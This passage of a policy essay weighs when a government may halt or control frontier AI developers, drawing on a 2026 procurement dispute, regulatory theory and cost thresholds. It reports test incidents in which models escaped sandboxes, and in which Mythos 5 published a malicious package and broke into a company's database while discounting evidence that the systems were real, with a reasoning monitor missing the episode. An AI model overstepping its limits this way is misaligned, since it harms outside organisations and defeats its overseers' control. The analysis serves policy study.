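The appeals court gave that distrust more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but does not revive the broader measures that Lin struck down.

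On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words showed which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

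### A dispute over terms of use

The department never accused Anthropic of breaking its safety policy. It objected to limits in the company's terms of use and wanted fewer precautions. The episode was therefore coercion over a contract, even if the appeals court's ruling stands, because nobody disputes that Hegseth threatened to designate the company unless it changed its terms.

The department had a reasonable argument about who should decide how to fight a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* holds that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does not explain banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

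The danger for safety policy is that the government can use its power as a customer to make a developer weaken its own limits. A company that expects to lose billions of dollars for keeping one restriction may not adopt another. Officials were trying to remove precautions, so the dispute cannot show how they would treat a developer whose precautions were too weak.

The procurement dispute offers better evidence about judicial review than the June suspension does. The California court blocked the measures less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, and the litigation exposed the mistaken claim that the company could shut Claude down remotely. The judges in Washington declined to intervene early because they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military supply during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. Both courts were reviewing procurement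 decisions that came with written reasons, and neither had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

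## When state intervention is justified

American law has no test for when an AI model is dangerous enough to stop, and the officials who suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 did not publish one. Researchers, advocacy groups and AI companies have proposed several grounds for state intervention. Some concern a company's conduct, such as an accident or a refusal to open its records, while others could apply even if every company kept its promises.

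### Accidents during testing

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models entered outside organisations' real systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

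All four of Anthropic's own cases happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator who had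 accepted the July explanation would have told the partner to fix its network and investigated no further.

A serious incident is a strong reason for an outside inquiry. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring companies to report safety incidents promptly and allowing a report or a whistleblower's disclosure to trigger a special examination. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar by signing an initial eight-week agreement with METR that lets staff share confidential information about the incidents.

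The incidents are a weaker reason to withdraw a product. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that its public models have, and found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. A more suitable order would have suspended tests of models without safeguards until an independent party had checked that the test environments were sealed.

A law also has to define which accidents companies must report. In a commentary on OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents it covered. A definition as narrow as California's would probably miss most of the 2026 cases, so a better one would also include a model's unauthorised entry into someone else's systems.

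### Refusals, breaches and weak policies

A regulator needs information to use any of its other powers, as *Frontier AI Regulation* argued in 2023. The paper proposed that a regulator be able to demand documents, inspect sites and require audits. If companies could refuse to comply, a careful company that opened its records would be worse off than a careless one that refused.

Concealment is worse than a refusal, because officials may not know that anything is missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation would penalise companies that knowingly make false statements about automated research or fail to keep the required records. But it would protect a company that corrects its own errors in good faith, and would never penalise one merely for a truthful disclosure. These protections matter because companies find many of their own failures, and would have a reason to search less if they expected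 a fine for each discovery. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for others.

Reviewers may also find that a company has broken its policy or that the policy is too weak. The response should depend on what the company failed to do. A late test usually calls for a deadline or a fine, while a missing safeguard on a model that needs one may call for a halt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would tie fines to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations. The proposal would also let governments block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

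Collman, Rogero and Brewer propose a stricter test of adequacy in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They argue that a company should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society, including risks it has not identified, and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. By this standard, a policy can be inadequate even if the company follows it fully. They reviewed five companies' policies, in versions no later than early 2025, and found that none included a process for putting probabilities on the risk.

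### Dangers that compliance does not remove

Competition can justify intervention even when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose two developers would each pause for two months of extra safety work if the other did the same, but either would lose $3 billion in sales by pausing alone. Neither pauses. A rule that binds both solves the problem, whereas an order against one moves customers to the other. Anthropic has cited the incidents of 2026 as one reason it supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown of frontier development.

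A further ground for intervention is that AI has begun to automate its own development. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal would cover this danger along with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for treating it separately. First, faster research can increase every other danger before regulators update their standards. Second, people check less of the work as machines do more of it, so the state has limited time to start monitoring it. Third, companies hold the evidence about whether progress is accelerating out of control or stalling, and they have reasons to keep it private.

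A doubling in the pace of research is hard to measure, as METR's study of Anthropic showed. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds a more practical test of whether people still have meaningful control of the research. Examiners would ask whether staff can and do step in before an AI system's work enters the next stage, whether they have enough time and information to check the volume of work, and whether company procedures keep important decisions in human hands. A company that failed this test would be a better candidate for intervention than one whose research had merely sped up.

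The last ground for intervention is a threat that no rule covers. Collman and colleagues give the example of highly persuasive models. Anthropic recognised this risk in its early 2025 policy but left it out of its commitments because too little was known about it. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, examiners would immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the company's policy covered, and their report could support an emergency order. This ground is the easiest to abuse because officials define the danger after deciding to act.

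### Graduated enforcement

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known answer to how hard a regulator should push. It describes a pyramid of measures with persuasion at the wide base. The regulator starts there, moves up to harsher measures if the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "tit for tat", after a strategy from game theory in which a player starts by cooperating, retaliates if the other side cheats, and forgives if the cheating stops.

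Some people in business obey the law only when it pays, but most obey it most of the time because it is the law. The first group will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while a regulator who mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of the second. Punishment also takes up inspectors' time with court cases. Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes and coal mines found that staff often tipped off friendly inspectors about problems their managers would not fix, while inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little.

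A pyramid of penalties also makes threats more believable. Suppose a ban would cost a company $5 billion, but the company thinks there is only a 0.5% chance that officials would dare to impose one. The ban's expected cost is $25 million. A $200 million fine with a 50% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $100 million, four times as much, so the milder penalty is the stronger deterrent. Ayres and Braithwaite make the same point about broadcasting regulators whose only real sanction was to take a station off the air, which was politically impossible in all but extreme cases.

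Their example of a pyramid has six steps, each of which has a counterpart for AI.

| Step in the original pyramid | Counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Demand for records, test results and access to staff |
| Warning letter | Published finding of a breach, with a deadline for fixing it |
| Civil penalty | Fine that rises with revenue and repetition |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecution of people who knowingly falsify safety records |
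| Suspension of a licence | Temporary halt to a release, an internal use or a training run |
| Permanent loss of a licence | Recall of a model and a ban on offering it again |

The European Commission already has most of these powers over models sold in Europe. In the United States, states can impose small fines and federal officials can use export controls to shut a model down, but there are few options in between. This helps explain why the government went from a request to a worldwide shutdown within days in June.

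*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) objects that a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels of enforcement when a risk is potentially catastrophic, because the disaster could happen while it is still trying milder measures. This objection applies directly to AI. The paper adds that companies often respond more to competition than to the regulator, and that harsh measures can damage the trust needed to return to milder ones.

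They also note that theories of enforcement offer little help in detecting violations. Their example is sea fishing, where British inspectors could not tell how many boats were breaking the rules. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with models that only a company's own staff can use. The pyramid therefore works best for late tests, missing records and weak controls, which examiners can find and companies can correct. The regulator needs permission to skip steps when a model might escape its developer's control.

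Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, argues that a third party has to take part because money will corrupt a regulator who deals with companies alone. Outside reviewers such as METR could fill that role, because they can tell the public when officials ignore a finding.

### Government control of a project

The state could also take control of AI development itself, a measure that goes beyond those in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will run some kind of project to build AI more capable than people. The companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts and work for the state much as Boeing does, while keeping their staff and owners.

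Aschenbrenner argues for such a project because he thinks AI far beyond human ability would be a decisive weapon. In his view, no chief executive should command it, for the same reason that none commands nuclear missiles, and only the state could protect it from Chinese spies. He also argues that in a crisis, officials could use part of a national lead to work on safety, whereas competing companies would have to coordinate first. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the facts changed every week.

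Aschenbrenner also makes some of the case against state intervention. He notes that the American atomic bomb effort began with a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 and then ignored a British report for months. He is not confident that a government AI project would be competent, but he defends it as the least bad choice.

*Soft Nationalization*, a later essay, argues that a single takeover is unlikely and that officials will probably gain control one power at a time. Frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike any industry that a government has nationalised before. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard argues that a government can seize computers and model weights, but not the tacit knowledge of researchers who resign.

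Government control would also remove the outside check. In 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If that department ran the project, a company could no longer refuse, and the state would review its own safety work. The courts, Congress and the constitution would still constrain the government, and Aschenbrenner considers relying on them better than trusting a chief executive. But much of the work would be secret, and judges tend to defer to the executive branch on military matters.

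Some people want public ownership for other reasons. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the American left should aim to seize the companies, which Ackerman regards as dangerous enterprises embedding themselves in the security state. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both been open to partial government ownership. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) discusses a reported offer by OpenAI of a 5% stake. A stake that small would give the government little say over safety but a financial interest in the company's growth, a kind of conflict that Anthropic's policy forbids its reviewers to have.

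Thierer rejects both government control and government ownership of AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution has produced calls for the state to manage it in the name of safety or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but we cannot infer from it whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

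### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, is the law most often mentioned as a route to government control. It would not let the government take ownership of a company. The original Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

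Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates its remaining powers:

- The government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. Agencies do this regularly, including for software.
- It can compel a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president sets. Presidents have barely used the power to allocate since the Korean War, so its limits are untested.
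- It can demand information. President Biden relied on this power when he required developers to report on training and safety tests.

The government's case therefore depends largely on what officials ask for. If they wanted Claude without the contractual limits on its use, they could argue that it was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it had never sold such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and forcing a company to change what its model expresses might violate the First Amendment.

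A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend it within days. But Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as objecting that Congress did not pass the Act as a tool "to extort American companies". Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the idea that week in favour of the supply-chain designation.

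For safety, the power to demand information is the most useful of the three, since the other two exist to get things made and delivered. The Act is also an unstable basis for intervention, because most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years and set conditions on the use of priority orders and allocation.

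### Weighing two errors

Officials can make two mistakes. They can stop a model that would have done no harm, or leave alone one that goes on to cause a disaster. Let p be the probability of serious harm, C the cost of a needless intervention, and L the loss that a successful intervention avoids, after subtracting its own cost. Intervening carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and waiting an expected loss of p × L. Intervention is the better choice when

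p > C / (C + L).

If a needless halt costs $1 billion and a justified one avoids a loss of $100 billion, officials should order a halt when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. At that threshold, they would be wrong about 99 times in 100. The state can therefore justify acting in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where nobody can prove that a model is dangerous.

The answer changes if intervention often fails, for example because a rival releases a similar model. It also changes if officials abuse the power. Let s be the chance that intervention works and A the average damage from abuse that comes with each use, such as favouritism or companies that stop reporting problems. The threshold becomes

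(C + A) / (s × (C + L)).

| | Always works | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Abuse costs $4 billion per use | 5.0% | 9.9% | 49.5% |

If state intervention often failed and was seriously abused, officials would need to think a disaster about as likely as not before intervening was justified. Rules that prevent abuse therefore protect companies and also let the state act on weaker evidence.

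The size of L matters just as much. If attackers could do the same damage with older models, stopping the new one prevents little loss. If L is only $1 billion, the threshold rises from 1% to 50%. The threshold is lower for a demand for documents. If the demand costs $1 million and could lead officials to prevent a $100 billion loss, a suspicion of 0.001% is enough to justify it.

Nobody can estimate p to within a percentage point, so the rule cannot settle a real case by arithmetic. It also gives strange results when the possible loss is human extinction, because a large enough L justifies almost any measure on almost any suspicion. The rule is mainly useful for showing what people disagree about. Anthropic's proposed ground for intervention is a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while Americans for Responsible Innovation would require imminent harm for an emergency order. Anthropic's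 ground fits the rule better, because a judge might not consider a 5% chance of catastrophe to be imminent harm.

### Halting now or waiting for harm

Collman and colleagues think the evidence for a halt is already sufficient. They believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone creates superintelligence with today's understanding, and that this is clear without a detailed risk assessment. They suspect that an honest accounting by the companies would show an unacceptable risk, and they invite any company that disagrees to publish its numbers. A halt passes even the most demanding test in the table for someone who puts the chance of disaster above one half.

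The strongest evidence for state intervention is the companies' own uncertainty. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in its incident. When Anthropic later tried its new monitors on that incident, one that reads the model's reasoning missed it because, based on that reasoning, it treated the systems as simulated. But the incidents do not show that disaster is likely. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Newer models took the harmful action in about 30% of simulated repeats, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A halt by one country might also fail if developers elsewhere continued.

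At the other extreme, some people would mostly wait for demonstrated harm. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that enforcing the law after the fact should remain the main way to police illegal conduct that AI makes possible. Ball is referring to people who misuse models, and he accepts that developers must bear at least some of the costs they impose on others. Thierer goes further. His general position is that governments should deal with harms as they appear.

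The 2026 incidents give this view some support, since they did limited damage and the companies learned a good deal from them before anything worse happened. Waiting would be sensible if small accidents always came before AI disasters. But the oldest of Anthropic's four incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, and a model might help someone release a disease without any smaller accident happening first.

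Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between the two. He wants compulsory testing now and thinks more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI systems become more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### Conditions for using the power

Several of the proposals agree on how the state should act once it has a ground:

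- Stated evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have named senior officials act on technical advice and satisfy criteria set in law. Anthropic also wants decisions based on technical facts.
- The least restrictive measure that would work. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "minimal sufficiency", and Sexton wants decisions to be reversible where possible.
- A time limit, which both Sexton and Americans for Responsible Innovation support.
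- Prompt court review of any order that officials want to extend.

The June suspension met none of these conditions. Officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, barred every foreign national, set no end date and used a statute that exempts most decisions from ordinary review. Even if the reported jailbreaks were grounds for acting, officials could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report by a fixed date, or to limit cybersecurity work to vetted customers in the meantime. If older models could do the same things, as Anthropic's tests indicated, L was small and even a short worldwide shutdown was hard to justify.

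METR found in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold but that the catastrophic risk was low. That finding warrants a confidential demand for the unredacted study and the records behind it, but not a halt. The published study supplies the stated evidence for the demand, which would have a deadline, and a judge could hear Anthropic's objections before the company handed anything over. If the records showed that staff could no longer meaningfully check the work, officials would have a reason to restrict automated research until staff could do so again.

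The hardest case is a company that keeps everyone out. Suppose Lakeshore, the invented developer, refuses to let government examiners see a model that only its own staff use. If no law requires access, Lakeshore has done nothing illegal, and officials can only ask. Suppose instead that a law does require it. The refusal might mean that Lakeshore is hiding a danger, or only that it fears for its trade secrets. If officials began with a 1% suspicion, and think a dangerous developer would refuse 90% of the time and a safe one 30%, their suspicion should rise to

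0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 2.9%.

That is above the 1% threshold in the simplest example but below most of the other thresholds, so a refusal alone is a poor reason for a long shutdown. Officials should first serve a written demand that protects trade secrets, then ask a court to enforce it with daily fines scaled to the company's revenue.

If Lakeshore still refused to let the examiners in, a court could suspend its internal use of that one model. The court would need to find only that Lakeshore had defied a lawful demand, not that the model was dangerous. Lakeshore could end the suspension at any time by admitting the examiners.
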